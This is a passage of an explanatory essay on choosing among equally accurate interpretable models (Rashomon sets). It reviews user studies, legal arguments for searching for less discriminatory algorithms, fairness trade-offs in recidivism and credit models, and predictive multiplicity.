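The most relevant experiment used additive models, the kind that GAM Changer edits. Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, recruited 108 people with at least two years of management experience and asked them to act as managers of a fictional bike-sharing company. The researchers had prepared 92 models that predicted demand about equally well. The models differed in which features they left out, how detailed their curves were, how many interactions between features they included, and whether some curves could only rise or only fall.

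All participants looked at several models and rated how helpful each was. For 53 of them, a program learned from the ratings and picked a model to suit the person. The other 55 got one at random. Everyone then used their model to write five insights for the company, which the researchers scored for specificity, use of context and complexity.

The program ended up with 44 different models for the 53 people. Rosenberger and colleagues take this as a sign that people's needs differ, but it is weak evidence on its own, because 53 random draws from 92 models would give about 40 different ones. The ratings are more convincing because, for a given setting, some participants consistently liked the models that had it and others consistently disliked them.

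Getting a preferred model made no measurable difference. Insights scored an average of 1.82 out of 6 with personalized models and 1.88 with random ones, and participants found both kinds equally useful. Rosenberger and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple, since it had only five features and most insights merely described the curves. The experiment also tested how helpful people found a model, not whether it fit their knowledge or values. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that people benefit from a choice of models simply because they have preferences.

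People seem able to correct a model when they know what is wrong with it. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, built a Rashomon set of image classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with stored examples. They added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, so the model learned to recognise the squares instead of the birds. They asked 31 people recruited online to remove every stored example that focused on a square. Each removal gave the user another near-optimal model without that example.

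Participants removed an average of about 81 examples and finished in 34 minutes. Computing took about two of those minutes, compared with 94 minutes for an earlier method that retrains the model. Accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. However, the researchers had told participants exactly what to look for, so the study shows that people without training can operate such a tool, but not how they would decide what they want.

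Donnelly and colleagues also tried the method on photographs of skin lesions. They wanted to remove ten stored examples that were redundant or did not focus on the lesion. The program let them remove nine but warned that every near-optimal model needed the tenth. When they removed it anyway, accuracy dropped from 70.4% to 57.9%. Mei's search for trees that do not use prior offences gives the same kind of warning before anyone spends time on a requirement the data cannot support.

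Some people may object to choosing one model at all. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) reports a study that asked members of the public what should happen when several accurate models disagree about a case, and found that they generally preferred to have a human decide. They also objected to relying on a single model and to deciding at random, according to UC San Diego's *When the stakes are high do machine learning models make fair decisions*. A TimberTrek user who exports one tree is still relying on a single model, even if they chose it carefully.

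TimberTrek does not show how the trees disagree about a particular person, but two newer dashboards come closer to doing so. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) presents a dashboard that plots, for each case, a range of predictions from models produced by automated machine-learning software. *Adapting Multiverse Analysis for Prediction* (2026) describes one for decision-makers that shows how an individual's predicted risk changes with the analyst's modelling choices, using predictions of reoffending as its example.

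## What choosing from the set can do for fairness and values

The loop that Rudin and colleagues recommend for searching a Rashomon set can also rank the trees, so a user can find the one that best meets a requirement such as fairness. For example, a court might want predicted risk never to fall as prior offences increase, and a lender might want similar approval rates for men and women. The loop can apply both kinds of requirement at once, even if nobody thought of either before computing the set.

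The list can also settle some disputes, such as over a lender's claim that no fairer model is as accurate as its own. A critic can check the claim by ranking every tree in the list by a fairness measure. The result applies only to trees of that type, built from those features and data, within the chosen tolerance (ε), but it is much better evidence than a few failed attempts to train a fairer model.

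### The legal argument for searching

US discrimination law gives some companies a reason to search for models with smaller disparities. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because of its effects on a protected group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes how a case proceeds. A rejected loan applicant first shows that approval rates differ between groups. The lender can answer that its model serves a business need, such as predicting default. The applicant can still win by producing an alternative that serves the need equally well with a smaller disparity.

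Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that companies should have to look for that alternative themselves. They reason that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model almost always exists, so a company that trains only one model has not shown that the model's disparity is necessary. The doctrine covers employment, credit and housing, so the argument does not directly apply to the bail decisions in TimberTrek's main example.

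It is unsettled how much a company must search for a less discriminatory model. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, note that the US housing department wrote in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", then in 2023 that some extra cost does not rule out an alternative. Under their proposed stopping rule, a company keeps retraining its model with different random choices until the expected reduction in disparity from one more model is no longer worth the cost of training it. Their algorithm puts an upper bound on that expected reduction, which the company could show to a court. In tests on credit and housing data, the gain per extra model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases was tiny after fewer than ten.

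A company that has listed every near-optimal tree has nothing left to search in that set, but it could still look for improvements by collecting other features or trying another kind of model.

### Removing a feature and measuring an outcome

TimberTrek's filters do not support this kind of search because they do not measure outcomes for different groups. The screen does not show whether Mei's 33 trees that use neither age nor sex treat young and old defendants, or men and women, alike.

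Suppose a tree uses no protected attribute and flags everyone with more than three prior offences as likely to reoffend. Suppose also that, among people who did not reoffend, 30% of group A and 15% of group B have more than three prior offences, perhaps because police patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily and record more offences there. The tree then wrongly flags people in group A at twice the rate of people in group B. A feature filter cannot detect this 15-point error-rate gap, which is a difference between groups in how often a model makes a given kind of mistake.

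Removing a protected attribute can widen a gap between groups. If women with a given record reoffend less often than men with the same record, a tree that ignores sex will overestimate the women's risk.

To rank trees by the gap, an analyst needs data that record each person's group, even if no tree uses it. The loop runs each tree on the people who did not reoffend, works out the share it flags in each group, and subtracts. It can do the same for reoffenders whom the tree misses. Here are three invented trees with five leaves each, tested on equal numbers of reoffenders and non-reoffenders in both groups:

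| Tree | Error rate | Wrongly flagged (A / B) | Gap | Reoffenders missed (A / B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0% | 30% / 15% | 15 points | 32% / 47% | 15 points |
| 2 | 31.5% | 24% / 20% | 4 points | 35% / 47% | 12 points |
| 3 | 32.0% | 27% / 18% | 9 points | 40% / 43% | 3 points |

The most accurate tree has the largest gaps, and giving up one percentage point of accuracy reduces them a lot. But Tree 2 is the fairest by one measure and Tree 3 by the other, so the choice between them depends on which mistake matters more, which the loop cannot determine.

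### Why the winner needs fresh data

The tree at the top of such a ranking probably looks fairer than it is. With 200 non-reoffenders in each group and a false-alarm rate of about 20%, chance typically moves the measured gap by about four points. If a thousand trees all have a true gap of eight points, some will have measured gaps well below eight, and the loop will put those first. The trees are tested on the same people and often make the same mistakes, which reduces but does not remove this effect.

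The remedy is to divide the data into three parts and use the first to compute the set, the second to rank the trees, and the third to measure the chosen tree's gap. Laufer and colleagues tested this procedure on census data with random forests. They trained up to 100 forests on resampled data, picked the one with the smallest disparity on a second dataset, and measured its disparity on a third. After repeating this 2,000 times, they found that training more forests reduced disparity on the third dataset on average, without making the chosen forest less useful to the firm. However, the more forests they trained, the less likely they were to pick the one that was actually best.

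Laufer and colleagues also show that a measured score can be badly misleading. A rule that selects exactly the people who repaid in the lender's old data, and every applicant in the new data, has perfect accuracy on the old data and zero disparity on the new data, but it is useless. They conclude that a court should ask how a proposed alternative can reasonably be expected to perform on future applicants, and should consider its complexity when judging this. Sparse trees do well by this standard because a tree with five leaves has little room to memorise individual cases.

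### How much a search can gain

A company might object that accuracy and equal treatment inevitably conflict. Laufer and colleagues prove that this is true only for models that are already extremely accurate. They measure a model's usefulness as the share of true positives it selects minus λ times the share of true negatives it selects, where λ here is the relative cost of a wrong selection, not the sparsity penalty. Some decision rule with equal selection rates is at least as useful as the company's model whenever the model scores no more than

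1 − min(n₁ ÷ n₊, λ × n₂ ÷ n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative cases, and b₁ and b₂ are the shares of positives in each group, with b₁ the larger.

Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, 50% of one group and 40% of the other would repay, and λ is 1. The limit is then 1 − (1,000 ÷ 1,100) × 0.1, or about 0.91. A model that approves 70% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not scores 0.40, well below the limit, so the conflict does not arise. But the proof relies on rules with access to everyone's true outcome, so it does not show that anyone could train the alternative. Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory rule is computationally intractable in general, but that a company with full information could efficiently find one that comes very close.

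Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, measured how much better a deliberate search does than a random choice. They treat a model as a list of yes/no decisions, one for each person. If an applicant has a 55% chance of repaying, changing the decision from approval to refusal lowers the chance of being right from 55% to 45%, which adds a tenth of an expected error. With 1,000 applicants and a tolerance of 0.4%, a lender can accept four more expected errors, or 40 such changes. In a group of 300 people, 40 changes move the approval rate by 13 percentage points. Their algorithm picks the changes that reduce the disparity most for the least added error.

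On a German credit dataset and a health dataset, the search eliminated the difference in positive predictions between groups while lowering accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On a census dataset, doing so lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points. Models drawn at random from the same near-optimal set were much less fair on average. Still, on the German data, with a tolerance of 2%, the fairest of 40 random models would be expected to cut the disparity by 46%.

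These figures are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for TimberTrek, because a tree cannot change the decision for 40 borderline people without changing it for everyone else at the same leaf.

Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, studied models small enough to read, without listing them. Their program first finds the lowest possible error. A solver then looks for the model with the lowest value of a fairness measure, subject to limits on error and size. A second run finds the highest value. Together, the two runs give the measure's full range on the training data and prove that no model in the set falls outside it.

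They used this on scoring systems, which add up whole-number points for a person's features and compare the total with a threshold. They set the tolerance as a share of the gap between the best model's error and the error from always predicting the more common outcome. If those errors are 30% and 45%, a tolerance of 20% allows an error of up to 33%.

At that tolerance on the COMPAS data, scoring systems with five non-zero weights always predicted reoffending more often for African-American defendants than for others, by at least 18.7 percentage points on average across the samples. On a dataset of credit-card customers, systems with up to 15 weights could favour either sex. With at most nine weights and a tolerance of 5% or 10%, even the systems most favourable to women predicted default more often for women on average. The exact figures are uncertain because each sample had only 500 people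 and the results varied a lot between samples.

Small models may therefore match large ones in accuracy but offer fewer ways to be fair. This qualifies the optimism of Rudin and colleagues, who expect a large Rashomon set to contain both simple models and models that meet fairness requirements. If no listed tree has an acceptable gap, an analyst should try a lower sparsity penalty or a larger tolerance before concluding that the gap is unavoidable.

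Searching for a model without first listing all the near-optimal ones saves memory, but every new requirement means solving another hard problem, which brings back the interaction bottleneck. Langlade and colleagues allowed an hour of computing for each run and sometimes had to restart a run several times.

### A test on prison releases in Catalonia

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, tried a similar search on data from RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Judges consider its results in parole decisions. Singh and Castillo worked with justice department researchers to write a program that applies the legal definition of reoffending, and used it to label 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019.

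They fitted scoring systems instead of trees, and required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a person's score. They started with a plain system chosen for accuracy, then searched for others with an error at most one percentage point higher and smaller gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They kept 78.

To get one decision from the 78 systems, they propose a lowest-risk policy, which gives each prisoner the lowest score from any of the systems. They justify this by the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. The table compares the results for people released in 2019, whose records they had not used for training. Balanced accuracy is the average of two figures, the share of reoffenders classified correctly and the share of non-reoffenders classified correctly.

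| Measure | RisCanvi as used | Plain scoring system | Lowest-risk policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 55.3% | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 5.2% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Reoffenders missed | 84.3% | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| Largest gap in wrongly flagged | 7.5 points | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Largest gap in reoffenders missed | 15.0 points | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |

On the training data, the policy cut the plain system's gaps by about half, from 30.1 points to 14.2 for people wrongly flagged and from 15.7 to 8.9 for reoffenders missed. On the 2019 data, it had little room to improve. One gap was already down to 2.5 points, a figure that varied by about two points between runs, and the other did not change. Most of the improvement over RisCanvi came from better labels, more data and a new scoring system, all introduced before the search for fairer models began.

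For releases from 2015 to 2018, the training data included only people who had reoffended, because too little time had passed to confirm that the others had gone five years without reoffending. This probably helps explain why the training gaps were so different from those in 2019.

The policy has a larger effect on the balance between the two kinds of mistake. Among the 1,881 people released in 2019, it would wrongly flag about 200 fewer than the plain system and miss about 75 more who reoffended. Some of the benefit may not depend on having 78 models, since raising the plain system's threshold would also shift mistakes in this direction and balanced accuracy hardly changes. Singh and Castillo acknowledge the harm to public safety and argue that the institution should bear the burden of doubt because the prisoner cannot see or contest the choice of model.

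### Who chooses, and for whom

Two models can be equally accurate and equally fair to groups yet disagree about the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity. If two trees each misclassify 31% of defendants, they could disagree about as many as 62%, because they disagree whenever exactly one is wrong. For COMPAS, *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* cites estimates that the choice among linear models affects 44% of people and the choice among decision trees affects 69%.

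The disagreement in Catalonia was milder. Two systems picked at random from the 78 agreed on 91% of people on average, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%, even though the systems gave quite different weights to the same features. Most of the disputed cases were close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that their requirements for rehabilitation and fairness had already excluded many of the models that would have disagreed. They also note that the 78 systems are only a sample, so another near-optimal system might disagree with all of them about a particular prisoner.

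Searching for a fairer model can change whose decisions are affected by the choice of model. Dai and colleagues found that removing the disparity between women and men in the German credit data changed the decision for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men, whereas random near-optimal models changed it for 6.2% of women and 5.1% of men. The data included fewer women, so changing one woman's decision narrowed the gap more than changing one man's. Such changes help the disadvantaged group as a whole, but small differences in estimated probability determine which of its members benefit.

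How much this matters depends partly on whether a person has other chances. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) contrasts a job applicant, who can apply elsewhere, with someone facing a single legal or medical decision. A defendant at a bail hearing cannot ask for a court that uses a different tree. Job applicants also lose their other chances if every employer buys the same software.

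*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* reports a public survey that gives some guidance on what people would accept. Participants learned what multiplicity is, passed a comprehension check, and then judged one of eight uses of machine learning. Hearing that equally good models disagreed made them more likely to think the outcomes unfair, but not more likely to think the model unsuitable for use. They disliked random choice, which some philosophers recommend as the fairest way to resolve such disagreements. They preferred a human expert, who may be no more consistent than the models.

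TimberTrek lets its user choose the tree. Rudin and colleagues write that Rashomon sets "place substantially more control into the hands of human data analysts". This is better than leaving the choice to an algorithm's default settings, because an analyst can give reasons and answer for them. But the tool doesn't give defendants or borrowers a say, and their values may differ from the analyst's. An agency could address this outside the software, for instance by agreeing on the fairness measure with the people affected before anyone ranks the trees.

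Fixing the measure in advance would also make cheating harder. Ganesh and colleagues warn that a large set of good models makes it easier to find one that passes a fairness test without being fair in practice. An analyst could try ten measures and report only the one on which a favourite tree does best. An analyst can also be misled without cheating, by searching thousands of trees and trusting the best score.

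The comments that TimberTrek users attach to bookmarked trees are a partial safeguard, because an auditor can check the stated reason against the tree itself. However, users can write the comment after choosing a tree, and can leave out the measures they tried or the trees they rejected. An auditor who also has the full list of trees, the user's settings and new data can rank the trees again and see which ones the user passed over.

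### What "aligned" means

In these papers, aligning a model means finding one that agrees with its users' knowledge and obeys their stated constraints. Rudin and colleagues use the word for agreement with domain knowledge, and give rising risk curves and fairness requirements as examples of constraints. Wang and colleagues describe trees that "best reflect" the "knowledge and values" of domain experts and data scientists.

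Some of these values can be expressed as a number that a program can calculate for every tree, such as an error-rate gap. A user can apply others only by reading a tree and objecting to a rule in it. Both approaches require models small enough to list and read, with features that mean something to the user, such as age or prior offences. The method therefore suits small models of tabular data. It does not carry over to large language models, and Rudin told AIhub in 2026 that nobody yet knows what interpretability means for them.
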